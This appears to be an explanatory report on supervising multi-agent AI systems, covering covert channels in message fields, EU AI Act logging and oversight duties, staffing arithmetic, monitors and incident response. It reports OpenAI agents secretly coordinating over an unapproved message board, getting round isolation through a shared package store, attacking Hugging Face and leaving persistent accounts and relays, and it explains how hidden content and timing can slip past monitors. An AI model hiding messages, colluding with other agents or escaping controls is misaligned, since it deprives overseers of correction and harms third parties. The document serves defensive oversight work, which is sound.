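The ceiling applies to legitimate and hidden content combined. If the warehouse's rules determine which dock is correct, a robot can't use that field for anything else without sending a wrong value that an auditor could notice. Fields with more possible values leave more room for hidden content. A position along a 100-metre aisle, given to the nearest millimetre, has 100,000 possible values and can carry almost 17 bits. Rounding it to the nearest 10 centimetres leaves 1,000 values, or about 10 bits. The same calculation works for any field in VDA 5050 that has a fixed list of values.

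A robot that sends ten forms a second could send 150 bits a second, or about 67 kilobytes an hour, which is enough for a long document. The operator therefore has to limit the rate as well as the form. The calculation for the form also leaves out any information carried by the timing of messages.

### Shared resources as channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could let someone else's program process confidential data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking messages isn't enough, because the program might leave data in a file. It might also encode data in its bill, though restricting the bill's format would limit the leak to between a few bits and a few tens of bits. A program can also signal through a lock that stops two programs from using a file at once, or through its effect on the computer's speed.

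Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson considered it impractical. He proposed that any program called by a confined program must be either trusted or confined too. Isolating OpenAI's agents from each other did little good, for example, because they all shared a package store. Warehouse robots also share aisles and chargers, so one robot can affect another's behaviour without sending anything.

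Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every such channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that operators could close storage channels with little effect on performance, but that closing more indirect channels, such as timing, seemed to slow the system unreasonably. Lampson had suggested the less demanding option of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

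### Checking actions as well as words

Under ideal conditions, nobody can detect some kinds of hidden content from text alone, because an innocent message could have had the same words. Defenders should therefore limit channels and check actions as well as words. An operator can limit channels by using short forms for routine messages, keeping free text for work that needs it, and giving agents separate storage unless they have a reason to share.

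Checks on agents' actions work regardless of what the agents wrote to each other. Two robots that secretly agreed to take a pallet to the wrong dock would still have to move it, and a scanner at the dock would record its arrival. Zhao recommends routing important actions through a component that the agent doesn't control and that keeps its own record.

These checks are weaker when every action is allowed. For example, purchasing agents might secretly favour one supplier while staying within every spending limit. An auditor would have to compare many purchases with the offers the agents turned down to notice this, so the operator would need to keep records of those offers.

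## What human oversight of agent traffic requires in law and in practice

A busy fleet exchanges far more messages than a person could read. Limits on messages and independent checks on actions reduce the amount people have to review, but someone still has to interpret a warning and decide whether to stop the fleet. The EU's AI Act will require operators of some AI systems to appoint people to do this, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. The Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to record the messages agents send each other.

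### What the AI Act requires

The Act's main logging and oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its purpose falls within a listed area. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, these areas include critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Some duties fall on the provider, which supplies the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. An operator that buys its fleet from a supplier is normally a deployer.

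Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks or substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and supervise it in use. An order from one agent to another could be such an event, but the article doesn't mention messages. One provider might therefore store every message in full and another only the final result, and both could argue that they comply.

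The article is much more precise about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor would need a field like the last one for the aisle 6 rule. Legislators have not written a similar list for fleets of agents, though they could.

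Article 19, as reproduced by the legal adviser activemind.legal, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Both articles cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. If several companies share a task, each could comply while holding only its own part of the record. None of these three articles requires the logs to be protected against later edits or to be readable by people.

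Article 14 comes closer to requiring readable records. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can monitor its operation, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If agents exchange encrypted text or numbers from inside their neural networks, an overseer might not detect an anomaly until it affected the result. A regulator could treat this as a breach of Article 14, but the provider could reply that people can still interpret the system's output. The article's wording doesn't settle the question.

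### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. For systems in the listed areas, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For safety components of regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The same law moved the AI requirements for warehouse robots to machinery legislation.

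A system already on the market when its duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A supplier that launched an agent system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging rules for years by making no significant changes to its design.

According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, the duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents took effect on 2 August 2026, 16 months before the duty to retain logs. In theory, a provider might therefore have to report an incident without having been required to keep the logs that would explain it. This may matter little in practice, because the EU also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

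Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people notice when a system has changed substantially. An agent's behaviour can drift while it is in use, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

### Which agents and messages the Act covers

The Act doesn't define "AI agent", but the Commission has confirmed that agents can count as AI systems, according to *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), by the law firm ECIJA. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. A general-purpose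 agent would count as high-risk if its provider presented it as suitable for almost anything and high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable.

Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* explains that the draft treats some groups of agents as a single system. Suppose one agent summarises job applications, another scores them and a third recommends whom to interview. Because the agents together serve a high-risk purpose, their provider can't exempt the first by arguing that it only writes summaries. The messages between the agents become internal events of one high-risk system. A log without these messages would be a weak basis for the monitoring that *Article 12* is meant to support, so the Act probably applies indirectly to agent traffic in this case.

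Nugteren, a policy fellow at the research institute Mila who also works at Microsoft AI, points out that this doesn't help when separate companies control the agents and no single arrangement serves a high-risk purpose. In the drive motor order, for example, buying a spare part is unlikely to be high-risk, so the Act would not require the warehouse, the supplier or the courier to log the missing spending limit.

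Even for high-risk systems, the Act only partly covers interactions between AI systems. Article 72 requires providers to analyse, where relevant, how their systems interact with other AI systems. Nugteren objects that each provider sees only its own part of an interaction, and that the Act has no mechanism for providers to share what they find. She proposes verifiable identifiers for agents and structured logs that would let investigators reconstruct the sequence of messages. The logs' level of detail and retention period would depend on the risk, and she wants practical trials before the proposals become standards.

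Her general point about separate responsibility is stronger than one of the experiments she cites for it. In that experiment, a combination of two language models produced vulnerable software in 43 per cent of cases, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone. The paper's title, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, indicates that it is about people who combine models deliberately. The experiment shows that testing each model alone can miss a danger, but not how often agents create such dangers by themselves.

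Regulators can also preserve evidence after an incident. The Commission's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to retain any data and documents it considers necessary to check compliance, and it can inspect premises and copy records. A retention order could stop a company from deleting messages, but it can't recover messages that nobody recorded. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

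### Advice for systems with several agents

The Australian government paid Gradient Institute, a research organisation, for more specific advice on groups of agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides deployments by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest case, one organisation controls every agent. In the next, several organisations accept shared rules, as they might in an online marketplace. In an open environment, agents meet unknown counterparties and nobody is in charge.

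This division shows what an operator can do alone. A warehouse operator can require every robot in its own fleet to keep the same type of log. It can require the same of a supplier's agent only by contract or through the rules of a shared platform. If its agent meets a stranger's agent on the open internet, the operator can only record its own side of the exchange and refuse to deal with agents it can't identify.

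Reid and colleagues classify identity, logging and shared records as foundational controls because other safeguards depend on them. Agents can start other agents, so a log that names only the model is not enough. An agent should generally pass on only some of its permissions to the agents it creates, and the operator has to track those new agents until they stop.

An identifiable party should also answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it. Reid and colleagues compare this to a manager's responsibility for staff, but note that dismissal and liability don't deter agents. An agent's identity may also last for only one task. A log therefore has to lead back to a person or organisation that will still exist at the time of the audit.

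| Document | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to agent traffic |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Binding, but duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 | Event logs, six months' retention, competent overseers and a means of stopping |
| Commission's draft guidelines | Draft; not binding even when final | Linked agents with one high-risk purpose count as one system |
| Reid and colleagues | Advice; prescribes no particular controls | Identity and logging as the basis for other controls |
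| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Research priorities; not binding | Auditability as a principle |
| Nugteren | Policy proposal | Agent identifiers and logs of interactions |

A contract can make advice binding on the companies that sign it. Without waiting for legislation, the warehouse could require its supplier to pass on spending limits and keep the resulting messages for a year.

### What operators do now

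Reid and colleagues consulted at least ten people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and start-ups. They found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents on purpose, except in programming tools that delegate parts of a job. Companies mostly used agents for internal work that staff or software could check, or gave customer-facing agents narrow jobs with strict limits. Even when several agents handled a customer's query, often only one was active at a time.

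Agents that different employees use can affect each other through shared documents, calendars and code. A company might believe it has no traffic between agents to monitor when its agents already have several ways to coordinate. The consultations help identify such channels, but ten or so conversations can't establish what share of operators log them.

Companies that keep logs may still be unable to use them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most medium-sized companies have policies on how long to keep data, but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. This is a professional judgement, not a survey result, but an operator can test its own case by asking staff to find the messages behind one action from last month.

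### How much one person can supervise

The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face identified about 63,000 messages on the agents' main board, not counting files. Suppose that a person takes 30 seconds to read each message and decide whether it matters:

63,000 × 30 seconds = 1,890,000 seconds = **525 hours**

That is 15 weeks of reading at 35 hours a week, but the agents wrote the messages in less than a week. To keep up, OpenAI would have needed about ten people, each reading for eight hours a day. Thirty seconds is optimistic, since the experts in the study by In and colleagues took nearly twice as long per step.

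A large company could hire ten readers, but dividing the messages among them would create a greater problem by separating messages that belong together. One reader might see an agent ask for a login, another might see a different agent supply it, and a third might see only a report of success. None of these messages has to look alarming on its own. Readers would also be too slow. The message about a risky step gave other agents about 40 seconds to object. A person who opened it immediately and took 30 seconds to understand it would have had about ten seconds left to act.

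#### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can supervise. A simple formula is:

**FO = NT / IT + 1**

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person needs to deal with it. If each robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10, because the person has time to help nine other robots while one works alone.

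This assumes that no two robots need help at the same moment and that the person always notices when a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time vehicles spend waiting for attention. In their simulation of uncrewed aircraft, this reduced the predicted number one person could control by up to 67 per cent. The number fell by 36 per cent even with a highly automated system that involved the person only in exceptional cases, because people lost track of the situation. In the robot example, two minutes of waiting would reduce the fan-out to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

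A person who needs 30 seconds to read each message can read 120 an hour. If every agent sends 12 an hour, that person can supervise ten agents, and a fleet of 1,200 would need 120 people on duty at all times.

One person can oversee many more agents by responding only to alerts. If each agent works for 50 hours between alerts and each alert takes 15 minutes to investigate, the fan-out is about 200. However, the formula assumes that agents' problems are independent, and Reid and colleagues warn that many copies of one agent can share a flaw and fail in the same way. If all 200 agents raised an alert together, one person would need 50 hours to investigate them separately. An operator should therefore plan staffing for a failure that affects the whole fleet, and give staff a way to group related alerts.

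### Three ways to reduce the load

#### Read the messages with AI help

Supporters of automated reading want to catch a plan before agents carry it out. OpenAI aims to extend this approach to all work where a model has access to tools. Its monitors check available reasoning, tool use and sequences of activity for signs of problems such as deception, data theft and sabotage.

The main objection to automated readers is that they make too many mistakes and can't help much if nobody knows what the messages mean. False alarms could also recreate much of the original workload. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 63,000 messages, people would have 630 false alarms to investigate. At 30 minutes each, that would take 315 hours, well over half the time needed to read every message. If the rate were 0.1 per cent, the investigations would take about 32 hours.

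If a monitor only sorts messages by severity, people can investigate the worst cases first. This makes the load manageable, but the operator then depends on the monitor's ranking. If it rates a dangerous exchange as mild, people may not see it in time. Operators can estimate this risk by having people read a random sample of the messages that the monitor didn't flag.

#### Restrict who may communicate, and in what form

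Reid and colleagues recommend restricting agents through practices that organisations already use to manage people, such as giving each role the minimum permissions it needs and preventing anyone from both starting and approving an important action. Some companies already limit communication between agents to a single hand-off. One agent sends a customer's query, with its whole original context, to a specialist, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

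Restricting agents makes them less flexible, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge. A coding agent that can't ask another agent what it has found may repeat or break that agent's work. Agents may also get around the restrictions by a route that nobody thought to block, as OpenAI's agents did in the package store.

Restrictions on communication between agents make the remaining traffic easier to judge. In a test where agents have no legitimate reason to communicate, a single message between them justifies an alert, even if nobody knows what it means. OpenAI is combining several independent network barriers with traps designed to reveal attempts to get past them. These measures help only if a log captures the forbidden message, so operators need to monitor shared storage as well as official channels.

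#### Judge agents by their actions

A third group would start with agents' actions, because these cause the harm and instruments can record them whatever language the agents use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes compiling a complete inventory of an agent's external actions as the provider's most basic compliance task. An operator could use this inventory to decide which actions need a limit, an independent record or someone's approval.

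Critics object that an action may be irreversible by the time anyone sees it. Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. Nugteren cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which interactions between automated trading systems temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value within minutes, although no individual system malfunctioned.

Operators can meet the first objection by checking actions before they take effect. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which another model examines actions that need extra permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested from the Hugging Face attack. To control combinations of actions, operators can set limits for the whole fleet, such as total spending or the number of robots in an aisle. But they have to know in advance which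 totals matter, which is hard when agents can take an almost unlimited variety of actions.

The best starting point depends on the fleet. Warehouse robots can take few actions, and sensors already record many of them, so checking actions is comparatively easy. A research agent with internet access can do too many things to list, so restrictions matter more. Automated reading is most useful when agents need to write freely and people can still understand what they write.

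### After an alert

When OpenAI's on-call staff learned of the message board in June 2026, they advised that the run didn't need to stop. The company's later rules make it harder to reach that decision:

1. When a monitor detects concerning activity, the goal is to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.
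3. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Staff who want a run to continue therefore have to show that the alert is false. If everyone meets these targets, agents could keep working for up to an hour after detection. At the board's average rate, they would post nearly 400 messages in an hour. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs.

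The rules still depend on people responding to alerts. OpenAI is working on a system that would end evaluations automatically if staff didn't respond within a short time. A false alarm at night could then end an expensive test, so staff might press for a less sensitive monitor. An automatic pause that preserved the agents' state would reduce this pressure, because staff could check the run and then resume it.

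OpenAI is also defining which events staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. Such a rule would have required staff to escalate the message board when they first noticed it in May, before any agent had attacked another company. The company plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Restarts need a clear decision-maker as much as pauses do. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July before the leaders responsible for incidents knew how much the agents' communication mattered.

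These are one company's internal rules, which it can change. *Article 26* will bind deployers of high-risk systems, but it is less exact about timing. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay". After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The article also requires deployers to give overseers the necessary authority, training and support. A deployer would probably not meet that requirement if its night-shift worker saw every alert but needed a manager's permission to stop anything.

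An auditor should be able to check these arrangements before an incident. IAPP argues that an organisation chart is not enough. The operator should be able to name the reviewer, show what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and whom to contact next, and produce a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

#### What stopping breaks

Article 14 requires a way to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, but a state that is safe for one agent may be unsafe for a fleet. A robot that stops immediately may block a fire exit or strand another robot behind it. Under VDA 5050, the stop command may not arrive, and a disconnected robot keeps driving for a while. The operator therefore has to confirm that each robot has stopped, using the robots' reports and preferably separate sensors as well.

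Stopping a software agent can leave a transaction half finished. If a warehouse stops its purchasing agent after a supplier has reserved a motor, the warehouse may owe money for a part that nobody is delivering. It also has no power to stop the supplier's agent or the courier's. Contracts between the companies should name someone at each company who can stop its agents, and should set a time limit for that person to respond.

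Accounts and programs that an agent creates can remain after the agent is stopped. OpenAI's agents set up a persistent user account on the package store, and others had earlier built a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's service. Responders therefore have to revoke credentials and search for anything the agents left behind. They also need to preserve evidence before cleaning up, as OpenAI did in July when it kept the contents of the compromised store.

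OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task. A limited stop disrupts less, so staff may be more willing to use it early. But if agents have been communicating through an unapproved channel, the operator may not know which ones to stop. The operator can find some of these problems in advance by stopping part of the fleet on a quiet day and checking what still moves, spends money or accepts a login.
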